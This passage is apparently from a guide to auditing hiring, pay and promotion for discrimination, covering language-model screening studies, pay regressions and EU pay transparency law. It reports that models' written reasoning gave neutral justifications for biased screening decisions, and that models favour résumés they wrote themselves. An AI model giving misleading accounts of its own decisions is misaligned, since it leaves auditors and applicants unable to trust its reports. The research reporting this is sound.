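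Part of that gap may reflect differences in the jobs described. A male version might describe a "technical lead" and the matching female version a "people manager", which an employer could reasonably see as different experience. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with identical descriptions. Male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior HR expert.

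An audit's results also depend on which decision it tests. Most of the later models in the audit by Gao and colleagues were more likely to select women for interviews, but such a model could still suggest lower pay for them. An employer that uses a model for both interview and pay decisions has to audit both.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

Written instructions sometimes reduce a language model's bias. In one experiment, ChatGPT ranked résumés lower if they implied a disability, and telling it not to be ableist reduced the bias for all but one of the disabilities tested (University of Washington, 2024).

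Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that warning a model against bias can fail under realistic conditions. With short prompts and a warning, models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet treated groups almost equally. The researchers then kept the warning but added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Title VII also prohibits discrimination against white and male applicants.

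Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because the models also reacted to whether a candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or of a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications for biased decisions, so an auditor can't rely on it to detect bias.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal calculations. As a language model reads, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The method has four steps:

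1. Record the average activations for text about Black people and for text about white people.
2. Treat the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. Move the activations for every new résumé to that midpoint.

Apart from a rescaling step, the edit changes an activation v to v + (b − v·u)u, where u is the race direction, v·u is the résumé's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the Black and white averages. If the Black average is 2 and the white average is 6, the edit moves every résumé to 4. The researchers did the same for gender.

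The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below one point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one prompt. But the method requires access to the model's activations, which employers don't have when they use a closed model over the internet. It also doesn't remove neutral criteria that disadvantage a group, such as a rule against career breaks.

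### When a person makes the final decision

Many employers and some laws rely on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online in the United States, who completed 1,526 screening scenarios in total.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than from the other. Participants first chose without advice, and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

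| AI recommendations | Chose mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | Chose mostly white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favoured other candidates | 9% | 14% |

People followed severely biased advice 85% to 91% of the time, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, their choices closely matched the software's rate, with no significant difference.

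Because the four main candidates were equally good, the experiment doesn't show that reviewers would follow advice favoring a clearly weaker candidate. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference. Still, screening often involves choosing between similar candidates, and a bias that decides those choices can exclude many people.

Some participants took an implicit association test, like the one given to the French supermarket managers, before they saw any résumés. Their choices were less stereotyped, with shifts of about 13 percentage points. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern also concerned which groups people matched with which jobs, so it is weak evidence that the test made anyone resist biased advice.

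Scepticism only partly protected people from biased recommendations. Those who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when severe bias followed familiar stereotypes, such as associating white candidates with high-status jobs, but their choices shifted by 49% on average when the bias went against those stereotypes.

A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first is therefore not an independent check. The employer could ask reviewers to record their own choice before seeing the recommendation, and could give them a sample of rejected applicants without saying what the software decided. Wilson and colleagues tested neither measure. The form of the advice may also matter, because the tech assessors in the previous section saw numerical scores and rarely copied them.

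A model that summarises résumés can influence reviewers even if it doesn't recommend anyone. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the evaluative language shifted slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulation where another model judged the summaries, these shifts made decisions less stable, sometimes in a candidate's favour and sometimes against. An audit that compares only group averages could miss this effect because the gains and losses cancel out.

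### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. When the models judged the résumés, most strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Their preferences between different models' versions were less consistent.

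In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used to screen them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Xu and colleagues did not measure the effect on men and women or on racial groups, which would depend on how many people in each group use the employer's model. If 60% of men and 40% of women used it, and it raised a candidate's chance of being shortlisted from 20% to 30%, then 26% of men and 24% of women would be shortlisted, an impact ratio of 0.92. An audit that swaps the names on a résumé wouldn't detect this difference, because the writing is the same in both copies.

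Xu and colleagues tried to reduce a model's preference for AI-written over human-written résumés by telling it to ignore where a résumé came from, and by combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer current, so an employer should check whether its own model has the same preference.

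### A protocol for employers

1. Test the system as the employer will use it. Include real job descriptions, the full prompt, any company information and the real cut-off. Record the exact model version and settings.

2. Build pairs from many résumés, including borderline ones, where a small bias is most likely to change the decision. Use many names for each group and match them for how common they are. Add a version with no name, and vary pronouns, colleges and affiliations separately.

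3. Use enough pairs. If about 6% of pairs get different answers, as with GPT-3.5, an auditor needs roughly 1,200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap. Detecting a half-point gap takes about 19,000.

4. Run every résumé several times, since the answers can vary even at settings meant to prevent it. If the model compares candidates, rotate their order. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position in 93% of comparisons between a man and a woman. Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller advantage for first place in newer models.

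5. Check that the audit can find a bias. Lower one group's scores by a known amount and see whether the analysis detects it.

6. Report pass rates and score gaps for each combination of race and sex, with margins of error and a correction for multiple tests. Look at the highest and lowest scores as well as the averages. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that standardised effect sizes can look enormous when a model gives nearly the same score every time. If scores within each group typically vary by half a point, a one-point gap has an effect size of 2, which sounds far more serious than it is.

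7. Compare human-written and AI-written résumés that contain the same facts.

8. Test the reviewers too. Give them matched candidates with and without the model's advice, and measure the final decisions.

9. Calculate impact ratios for real applicants to each job as well.

10. Repeat the audit after every change to the model or the prompt. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) warns that a slight change in wording might trigger hidden biases. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect from two rewordings, but they tested only five models. Keep the original résumés for comparison and add new ones each time, in case a later model has learned from the old test.

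## Auditing pay and correcting it

Men at a company can earn far more than women on average even if the company pays men and women in the same job almost equally. The raw pay gap is the difference in average pay between two groups. The adjusted gap is the difference between employees who are alike on the factors a statistical model includes. In 2024 Payscale, a US pay-data company, analysed the salaries of more than 627,000 people and found that women earned 83 cents for every dollar men earned at the median, but 99 cents after controlling for job and qualifications. Emilio Castilla, an MIT professor who studies pay and promotion, cites these figures in *A Data-Driven Approach to Advancing Meritocracy* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) and argues that the key decision is what to control for.

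Take a company with 200 employees at two levels:

| Level | Women | Women's average pay | Men | Men's average pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60 | €58,000 | 40 | €60,000 | 3.3% |
| Senior | 20 | €97,000 | 80 | €100,000 | 3.0% |
| Both | 80 | €67,750 | 120 | €86,667 | 21.8% |

Closing the gaps within levels would cost €180,000, or about 1.1% of payroll, with raises of €2,000 for each of 60 junior women and €3,000 for each of 20 senior women. The raw gap would fall only to 19.2%, because two thirds of the men are senior, compared with a quarter of the women.

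### The audit in order

1. **Define pay.** Include bonuses, allowances and shares as well as salary, and convert part-time pay to its full-time equivalent. Otherwise a woman who works three days a week at a man's hourly rate appears to earn 40% less. Castilla describes a global company where women were missing out on merit bonuses because men were more likely to ask for them. The difference disappeared after HR made sure that everyone who qualified got the bonus automatically. An audit of salaries alone would not have found it.

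2. **Group comparable jobs.** Broad groups mix different kinds of work, while narrow ones may contain nobody of the other sex to compare with.

3. **Calculate the raw gap**, for the whole company and for each group.

4. **Fit a regression** of pay on sex and job-related factors to get the adjusted gap.

5. **Inspect outliers**, the people whose pay is far from what the regression predicts.

6. **Decide on raises** and set a budget for them.

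7. **Repeat.** The gap changes whenever someone joins, leaves or gets promoted, so Margrét Bjarnadóttir, who designs tools for closing pay gaps, advises employers in Smith Brain Trust (2020) to know their current gap and "not the gap you had a year ago".

Employers can manipulate the second step. In 2009 Chile began requiring firms to pay men and women equally for similar work. Gentile Passaro, Kojima and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) found that firms responded by segregating their staff by gender, since a firm that employs only women in a job has no men whose pay it must match. Where men outnumber women in the labour market, this can widen the pay gap the law was meant to close.

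Routine raises can also undo the corrections made after an audit. Emory Business describes an experiment in which people set raises for fictional employees who performed equally well, although the women started on lower pay. When participants chose percentages, the raises clustered around 5%, so the men received more money and the gap persisted. When they chose dollar amounts, raises depended less on existing pay. According to its *Pay review 2026*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority gave the largest percentage raises to strong performers who were low in their pay range, and women and men both received 3.5% on average. Giving women and men the same average percentage is not enough to close a gap, however. If everyone in the example got 3.5%, the difference between junior men and women would grow from €2,000 to €2,070.

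### The pay regression

The simplest regression for the example is:

ln(payᵢ) = a + b·womanᵢ + c·seniorᵢ + uᵢ

- ln(payᵢ) is the natural logarithm of employee i's pay. Taking logarithms turns percentage differences into fixed amounts, so a 3% gap counts equally at both levels.
- a is the predicted log pay of a junior man, the person with zero for both of the next two variables.
- womanᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Its coefficient, b, measures the gap between women and men at the same level.
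- seniorᵢ is 1 for senior staff and 0 for junior staff, and c is the extra log pay that comes with being senior.
- uᵢ is the residual, the part of the employee's pay that the other terms don't explain.

The computer finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Here b is −0.0325, and the adjusted gap is 1 − exp(b), or 3.2%. This gap is an average of the gaps at the two levels, with more weight on the junior level because the numbers of men and women there are closer to equal. Without the term for seniority, b would be −0.246 and the gap would be 21.8%.

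In a real audit, auditors also include terms for factors such as location and relevant experience. If the audit covers race as well as sex, Anderson, Bjarnadottir and Ross recommend adding terms for combinations such as minority women. Without them, the model estimates a minority woman's disadvantage as the sum of the disadvantages of being a woman and of belonging to a minority.

The residuals identify outliers, including underpaid men. An employee with a residual of −0.20 earns about 18% less than the model predicts. The auditor should first check the data for mistakes, then look for a documented reason, such as a recent move from a lower-paid job.

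All of this is less reliable in small job groups. Suppose pay within a job typically varies by 10% around its average. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a gap of 0.9% is statistically significant. With five men and three women, the gap has to reach about 18% to be significant. A company-wide regression can use everyone's data to estimate the effect of experience or location, but *An approach to gender pay equity analysis using Bayesian hierarchical regression* (2020) points out that estimates may still be unreliable for groups that are small or have few members of one sex.

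Hierarchical regression deals with this by pulling each group's estimate towards the company average, most strongly for groups with the least data. Suppose the company-wide gap is 3%, true gaps in different jobs typically vary by two percentage points around that, and the group of eight has a measured gap of 15%. The model would estimate that group's gap at about 4%. This prevents costly reactions to noise, but if the group's true gap is 15%, the model will understate it. For a group this small, reading the personnel files is a better check than any regression.

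### Which factors to control for

The argument for controlling for level is that senior staff do different work. Closing the raw gap with a flat raise for every woman would take €18,917 each. Junior women would then earn €76,917 and junior men €60,000, which few people would call equal pay. The raises would cost €1.5 million, or 9.6% of payroll.

The argument against controlling for seniority is that the employer decides who is senior. Suppose ten of the junior women do the same work as the senior men. Each is underpaid by €42,000, but the regression compares them with junior men and estimates a shortfall of €2,000. The comparison can mislead even when job levels are correct. If women had to be better than men to become senior, senior women paid the same as senior men would still earn less than men of equal ability.

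Performance ratings raise a similar dispute. Employers want to reward good work, and a performance bonus might look like discrimination if the model omits ratings. Controlling for ratings can also expose unfairness. Castilla (2008), in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, used personnel data from a large service company and found that women and minorities received less than white men with equal ratings. But a rating is a manager's opinion and can be biased, like the labels discussed earlier. Suppose men and women do equally good work and a top rating adds 10% to pay, but managers give that rating to 40% of men and 20% of women. Women then earn 1.9% less on average, but a regression that controls for ratings shows no gap.

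Past salary is the hardest control to defend. An employer may have paid a man more because he was already earning more and would not have moved otherwise. That explains the difference without showing that his work is worth more. If all the junior women in the example had started on 3.3% less than the men and everyone had since received the same percentage raises, controlling for starting salary would remove the whole gap from the results, and the company would be using the old disparity to justify the current one.

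The employer can report results from several models, starting with the raw pay gap, then controlling for type of work and location, then adding level, and finally ratings. A large drop in the gap at one step shows which decision to investigate. The auditor can then run a separate regression with level or rating as the outcome to check whether men and women with similar experience start at the same level, or whether those with similar output get the same ratings. If they don't, an adjusted gap of zero is weak evidence that pay is fair. Even if entry levels are fair, promotions need a separate analysis.

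### Google's underpaid men

Google's 2018 pay audit, published in March 2019, attracted attention because it found that some men were underpaid. Google calculates each employee's pay with a formula based on the market rate for the job, location, level and performance rating. Managers can change the result if they give a reason. Each year the company tests for differences by sex and race in every job group large enough for statistical analysis. Where it finds a significant difference, it raises pay across the affected group.

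According to Google's *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably*, the 2018 audit covered 91% of staff and led to $9.7 million in raises for 10,677 people, an average of about $900 each. Part of the total went to Level 4 software engineers, a large job group in which managers had given men less discretionary money than women. A separate check on offers to new employees accounted for 49% of the total, so the gap among engineers accounts for at most about half.

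MPR News' *Google pay study finds it underpaid men for some jobs* (2019) reported that Google did not say how much of the money from its pay adjustments went to men. Bustle, citing the New York Times, reported that men were 69% of Google's employees and received more than 69% of the adjustments.

Critics objected that the audit did not check whether employees had been assigned the right job level. If Google hired a woman at Level 3 and an equally experienced man at Level 4, the audit would compare her pay only with that of other Level 3 employees. Big Think quoted Joelle Emerson, whose consultancy advises companies on diversity, as saying that Google's approach reflected a "flawed and incomplete sense of equality". Google acknowledged that levels, ratings and promotions affect pay, and announced a review that would start with the levels it assigned to new employees.

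The finding about the men could be right even if the objection is valid. The men could have received too little discretionary pay for their level while some women were at too low a level. Each problem would need its own remedy, and the audit tested only for the first.

### Who should get the raises

An average can conceal who is underpaid. Suppose that 40 of the 60 junior women in the example already earn €60,000, the same as the men, and the other 20 earn €54,000. Their average is still €58,000, and the adjusted gap for the whole company is still about 3%. All the senior women earn €97,000. The employer could allocate raises in several ways:

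| Method | Who gets a raise | Cost | Adjusted gap afterwards | New pay of the 20 lowest-paid women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | All 80 women, 3.4% each | €183,000 | 0% | €55,800 |
| Largest outliers | 20 junior women, €6,000 each | €120,000 | 1.2% | €60,000 |
| Match men at the same level | 20 junior women, €6,000 each; 20 senior women, €3,000 each | €180,000 | 0% | €60,000 |
| Cheapest route to zero | 20 senior women, 8.7% each | €168,000 | 0% | €54,000 |

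Raising the whole group's pay is simple, but half the women who benefit were not underpaid, and the 20 who were furthest behind remain about €4,200 short. Raising pay only for the largest outliers, here anyone more than 5% below men at the same level, gives the money to the people with the strongest individual claims but leaves senior women 3% behind. The third method fixes both problems, but it is easy to use here only because all the men at each level earn the same.

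The cheapest route achieves a zero coefficient and gives nothing to the 20 women who are underpaid by 10%. To see why, consider how far one person's raise moves b. The effect is proportional to:

womanᵢ − expected share of women among people with the same characteristics

This is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a senior woman and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for a junior woman. A 1% raise therefore moves the coefficient twice as far when it goes to a senior woman, but costs less than twice as much. The company can bring the coefficient to zero by paying senior women €105,400, more than senior men, to offset what it still underpays junior women.

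Anderson and colleagues studied this strategy in *On a Firm's Optimal Response to Pressure for Gender Pay Equity*, using formal analysis and one employer's pay data. They asked how a profit-maximising firm would reduce its measured gender pay gap at the lowest cost. The people most likely to get raises were those in low-paying jobs whose characteristics resembled those of men at the firm. The measured gap could fall by a much larger percentage than women's pay rose.

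They also found that the cheapest solution might include raises for some men, and that raises for certain women would widen the gap. With several controls, the formula above uses a straight-line prediction of the share of women, which can fall below 0% or above 100%. If the model predicts a share of 105% for people with a certain woman's characteristics, her value is 1 − 1.05, or −0.05, so raising her pay widens the measured gap. If it predicts −5% for a certain man, his value is +0.05, so raising his pay narrows the gap. These values don't measure whether either person deserves a raise.

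In their later paper, Anderson and colleagues compare the cheapest approach with a more equitable one. The equitable approach can cost much more, especially where gaps are larger in high-wage jobs or where the employer wants to close gaps for many groups at once. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. According to Maryland Today, Anderson and Bjarnadóttir co-founded PayAnalytics, which sells software that measures pay gaps and suggests raises, and Ross advises the company. Their results still give buyers of such software reason for caution, because a tool that promises to close the gap for the least money may choose the cheapest raises over more equitable ones.

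If a tool recommends raises mostly for women, they may be underpaid or the tool may be reproducing an existing bias, and only further investigation can show which, according to Maryland Smith. The most defensible procedure is to apply one rule to everyone, raising the pay of any man or woman whose pay is well below the prediction without a documented reason, and then to check whether a gap between the groups remains. This also carries less legal risk in the United States than giving a raise only to women. If a gap remains, the employer should look for the pay practice causing it before spending more.

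### Making managers answer for pay decisions

Raises correct past pay decisions, but managers may recreate the gap at the next pay review. Castilla tested a remedy at a large US service company. In 2004 he showed senior managers his analysis of the company's merit raises, and they introduced procedures, including oversight by a committee, to make pay decisions more transparent and hold managers accountable for them. His *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) compares raises before and after the change, using data on more than 5,000 employees in each period.

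From 1996 to 2003, women and Black employees ended each year with about 0.4% less pay than US-born white men with the same rating, job, work unit, manager and previous salary. The shortfall was about 0.5% for Hispanic employees and 0.6% for employees born abroad. On a $50,000 salary, 0.4% is $200, and a shortfall that recurs every year accumulates. From 2005 to 2009, none of these differences was statistically significant.

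The distribution of ratings did not change significantly for any group, so managers do not appear to have avoided the new rules by giving some groups lower ratings. The results were similar for the 3,193 employees who worked there throughout, so turnover doesn't explain them.

The company had no comparison group, however, so something else that happened around 2004 could have contributed. It introduced accountability and transparency together, so it is unclear which mattered. The managers also knew that a researcher had already found a problem. The estimate for women after the change was still about −0.2%, so a small gap may have persisted.

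A larger and better-controlled study found no evidence that an accountability intervention narrowed the gap in ratings between white and minority employees. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, published in Psychological Science in July 2026, used a preregistered analysis and involved 3,266 managers at one company who rated 17,149 employees. The researchers think neither a small sample nor inattentive managers explain the result. Wording similar to the intervention's did change people's decisions in an online experiment with hypothetical employees.

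The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The company Castilla studied supervised pay decisions for years, and its gap arose after managers had assigned the ratings, whereas the field experiment tried to change the ratings themselves. An employer that adds an accountability reminder to its rating form should not expect Castilla's results.

### What happens when employers must publish their gaps

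A law Denmark passed in 2006 required larger firms to compile pay statistics for men and women. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) compared these firms with smaller, exempt firms. The law reduced the gender pay gap by about two percentage points, or 13% of its previous size, mostly by slowing the growth of men's pay. Total wage costs fell, but so did productivity, and profits did not change noticeably.

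The United Kingdom has required employers with at least 250 staff to publish their raw gender pay gaps since 2018. *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* uses a similar comparison with smaller employers and finds that the gap narrowed by 1.6 percentage points, again mainly because men's pay was lower than it would otherwise have been. Changes in who worked at these employers did not explain the result.

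These studies provide stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because exempt firms show what would probably have happened without the law. Whether the outcome is a success depends on the aim. Suppose the company in the example had planned a 3% raise for everyone but then gave it only to women. The junior gap would shrink from 3.3% to 0.4% and the company would save €312,000, but women would earn no more than under the original plan.

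Someone who thinks men were receiving an unearned premium may see this as fair, but someone who wants underpaid women to be compensated will not. The reported gap can fall whether or not women's pay rises, so an employer should also publish the change in each group's average pay.

An Icelandic law that took effect in 2018 required employers with at least 25 staff to have an accredited auditor certify, every three years, that their pay system met a national equal-pay standard. The auditor examines how the employer classifies jobs and sets pay, so a company can pass with a large raw gap. The company in the example could spend €180,000, have a good case for certification and still have a raw gap of 19.2%. Iceland's gap was already narrowing before 2018, so the continued decline does not show that certification worked. The evidence from Denmark and the UK is much stronger because researchers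 there could compare similar employers above and below a size limit.

### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive combines published pay figures with a duty to act on them. According to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026), employers must report their overall pay gap and the gap in each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. To judge equal value, they must consider skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and must not undervalue soft skills. Jobs with different titles can therefore belong to the same category.

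An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment, together with workers' representatives, if three conditions hold:

1. The average pay of men and women differs by at least 5% in any category of workers.
2. Objective, gender-neutral factors do not justify the difference.
3. The employer has not corrected it within six months of submitting its report.

A gap of 5% triggers an assessment, but a smaller gap can still be unlawful. The company in the example would report a raw gap of 21.8%, but it would not have to carry out an assessment because the gaps in its two categories are 3.3% and 3.0%. That would be true even if 20 of the junior women earned 10% less than the men, because the test uses the category average. The result also depends on how categories are defined. If the two levels counted as one category, the gap would be far above 5% and the company would have to justify it by the difference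 in the work.

The threshold has a precedent in Portugal, where a 2018 revision of the law imposed fines on larger firms that kept a gender pay gap above 5% (Alam, Lehrer and Pereira, 2023, *Labor Market Consequences of Pay-equity Laws*).

Employees also gain the right to ask for their own pay level and the average pay of men and women in their category, and the employer has two months to answer. Employers must tell job applicants the starting pay or pay range. They may not ask what applicants earned before, which makes it harder for an old pay gap to carry over into a new job. Workers who prove pay discrimination can claim full back pay and compensation for other losses, with no upper limit.

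Employers with at least 150 workers must submit their first report in 2027. After that, those with 250 or more report every year, and those with 150 to 249 report every three years. Member states may let employers with 100 to 149 workers wait until 2031.

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia met that deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026). In September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) counted 22 countries that had not fully done so. Spain has since passed a decree that took effect on 19 November, and Deloitte's tracker gives this picture as of 20 November:

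| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Main law in force | Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Spain |
| Law adopted but not in force | Finland |
| Only some duties in force | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Poland |
| Bill in parliament | Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Romania |
| Draft not yet in parliament | Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal, Sweden |
| No published text | Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovenia |

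Sweden's government has said it does not intend to introduce its draft and wants the EU to reopen the Directive. The European Commission told the Polish news site money.pl in June that it might start infringement proceedings over late implementation (*Polskę czeka kara za brak jawności płac?*, 2026).

Even where the law is in force, the rules for employers differ by country. Malta gives employers eight days to answer an employee's request for pay information. Spain's reporting duty starts at 50 employees. Lithuanian employers will send monthly payroll data to the social insurance authority, which will calculate their pay gaps. Italy presumes that the job levels in national collective agreements comply with the Directive, which saves employers work but gives them less reason to ask whether those levels undervalue jobs that women usually do.

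The figures may not be comparable between countries either. The Dutch proposal would not adjust annual pay for part-time work, so a Dutch employer could report a large gap even if men and women earn the same hourly rates. A multinational that wants to compare its own offices will need to run the same regression in each country, regardless of what it must report there.

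## Reviewing promotion and retention

Raises within each job level can't close a pay gap that comes from differences in promotion. Benson, Li and Shue (2022) found in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* that job level accounted for about 70% of the gap between men's and women's salaries at a large North American retail chain. Women were 56% of entry-level workers in its stores, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers. These figures don't show whether women didn't apply for promotion, applied and were turned down, or left before they could be promoted, and each cause would need a different response.

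### Who could have moved up

The 200-person company from the pay audit has 100 junior staff, 60 of them women, and 100 senior staff, 20 of them women. Suppose it promotes five women and five men to senior posts. Only junior staff can move up, so it promotes 8.3% of the eligible women and 12.5% of the eligible men. The women's rate is 0.67 times the men's. Comparing women's half of the promotions with their 40% share of all staff would hide this gap.

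The Gender Equality Commission in the Australian state of Victoria uses the whole workforce as its benchmark, and generally expects women's share of promotions to match their share of staff. That is easy to calculate for many organisations at once, but it would miss the problem in this company. A better comparison uses the eligible pool, which the employer can build in four steps:

1. Choose a date before the decisions and list everyone who met the requirements for promotion on that date.
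2. Keep people who were on leave, worked part-time or resigned soon afterwards.
3. Record which posts were open, since nobody can win a promotion where there is no vacancy.
4. Calculate what share of each group met the requirements at all.

The last step matters because an eligibility requirement can itself be the barrier. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution where women were less likely to win promotion early in their careers. Differences in who led project teams were crucial in explaining the gap. If that employer counted only people who had led a team as eligible for promotion, the gap might disappear from its figures.

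### Finding the step where a gap opens

Promotion usually takes several decisions, some by the employee and some by the employer. Here is an invented promotion round with 200 eligible men and 200 eligible women:

| Step | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Nominated by their manager | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 0.94 |
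| Rated ready | 40 of 80 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Chosen | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Whole process | 20 of 200 (10%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 0.60 |

The panel that makes the final choice treats men and women alike, so an audit of its decisions would find no difference between them. If women had applied at the same rate as men and nothing else had changed, 15 women would have won promotion instead of 12. Equal ratings would also have raised the number to 15, and equal nominations to about 13. These estimates assume that the additional women would have done as well at the later steps as the women who actually reached them.

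At one of Europe's largest manufacturers, the gender gap in promotion began with applications. *The Broken Rung* (Haegele, 2024) studied more than 30,000 of the firm's white-collar and management staff in Germany from 2015 to 2019. Employees had to apply for promotion, so Haegele could separate wanting a post from getting it. Women in lower-level jobs were 27.4% less likely than men to apply for an early promotion, but women already in leadership posts were no less likely than men to apply for the next one.

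The main deterrent for women was managing a team. Men were more than twice as likely to apply for a promotion if it involved leading a team, but women were not. Differences in confidence, working hours and family circumstances did not explain the gap. In a survey that half the staff answered, women were more likely than men to overestimate how large teams were and how often conflicts arose. They were also more willing to give up pay to avoid large or unfamiliar teams. Together these differences explained about half the gap in applications to lead teams. Haegele suggests smaller teams, job advertisements that state the team's size, and a chance to shadow a current leader, but did not test these changes.

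Managers have a reason not to nominate good subordinates for promotion, because they may lose them. Benson and colleagues cite earlier work by Haegele in which managers held back their best people, and this reduced women's promotion rates more than men's.

### Following everyone who started together

To see what happens to people who give up waiting for promotion, an employer can follow a cohort, such as everyone who joined at the same level in the same year, and keep those who leave in the count. Data from a single promotion round can't show this.

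Comparing promotion rates only among current employees can hide a large gap that appears when everyone who joined is counted. Suppose 100 men and 100 women joined a company five years ago. The company has promoted 30 of the men and 20 of the women, and another 30 men and 50 women have left without a promotion. Among people who still work there, it has promoted 30 of 70 men (43%) and 20 of 50 women (40%), which looks almost equal.

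Counting only people who stayed can also create a gap. If the company had promoted 20 men and 20 women and then lost 40 men and 20 women, the promoted share of current staff would be 33% for men and 25% for women.

Comparing only the people who won promotion is also misleading. The 30 men and 20 women might both have waited three years on average, but those averages leave out everyone who is still waiting. If women had to meet a higher standard, the promoted women would perform better than the promoted men, and the employer might take their success as proof that its system was fair.

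Even data on a full cohort don't show what happens to people after they leave. A woman who resigns to take a more senior job elsewhere has advanced, but her old employer records only a departure. *Diverse Routes to Leadership*, a 2026 conference paper on the careers of 13 million US workers, finds that the use of internal promotions and outside moves differs sharply by gender and race. Employers can use exit interviews to record the level of a leaver's new job.

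### Performance and potential at a retail chain

The study of the retail chain provides the most detailed evidence on the rating step. It covers 29,809 management-track employees, 41% of them women, between 2011 and 2015. Each year managers rated their subordinates low, medium or high on performance and potential. Many large firms use this tool, known as a nine-box grid. Performance meant results in the current job, such as meeting sales targets, while potential was a forecast of what the person could contribute in future. The company didn't show employees their ratings, but used them to list candidates when a post opened.

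Women did better than men on the first scale and worse on the second:

- They were 7.4% more likely to get the top performance rating.
- They were 28% less likely to get the top potential rating, and 12% more likely to get the lowest.
- About 11.0% of women won promotion each year, compared with 12.6% of men.

Differences in potential ratings accounted for about half the promotion gap, and a third of the gap that remained after adjusting for performance, age, length of service, race and workplace. This is a statistical breakdown and doesn't prove that equal ratings would have closed half the gap. A manager who already wanted to promote someone might have rated his potential highly to justify the promotion.

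Women performed slightly better the following year than men who had received the same two ratings, although they should have done worse if they really had less potential. *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) puts the difference at about 0.03 points on the three-point scale. Managers still gave the women lower potential ratings the next time.

Benson and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gap in ratings. Women were less likely than men to leave the company. They took only about 0.05 months more leave a year, while managers would have had to expect about four extra months to justify the gap. The researchers also considered whether managers had overrated women's performance, but among 1,062 sales workers with both sales figures and ratings, women sold more relative to their targets and still got lower potential ratings.

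Women may also have turned down promotions, which the data would not show because they do not include offers. This could matter most for promotions to another state, which women were 62% less likely than men to receive. Potential ratings explained only 12% of that gap. Within a state, where 90% of promotions occurred, the gap was 10% and the ratings explained 77% of it.

The evidence is weaker on whether the company held women to a higher standard. To test this, Benson and colleagues looked at people who were promoted only because many posts were open in their type of job. Among these borderline cases, women later performed better than men. But the gap between the estimates in the appendix is 0.05 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.03, so chance could explain it.

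### What a promotion model would learn

An employer might hope to avoid managers' opinions by training a model on its records. The result would depend on the label. This table uses figures from the appendix for four of the nine boxes. The last column shows how much higher people's performance ratings were a year later than those of people with low ratings on both scales:

| Current ratings | Men promoted in a year | Women promoted in a year | Later performance |
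|---|---|---|---|
| High performance, low potential | 8% | 6% | +0.80 |
| Medium performance, medium potential | 17% | 15% | +0.47 |
| High performance, medium potential | 25% | 25% | +0.81 |
| High performance, high potential | 35% | 33% | +0.85 |

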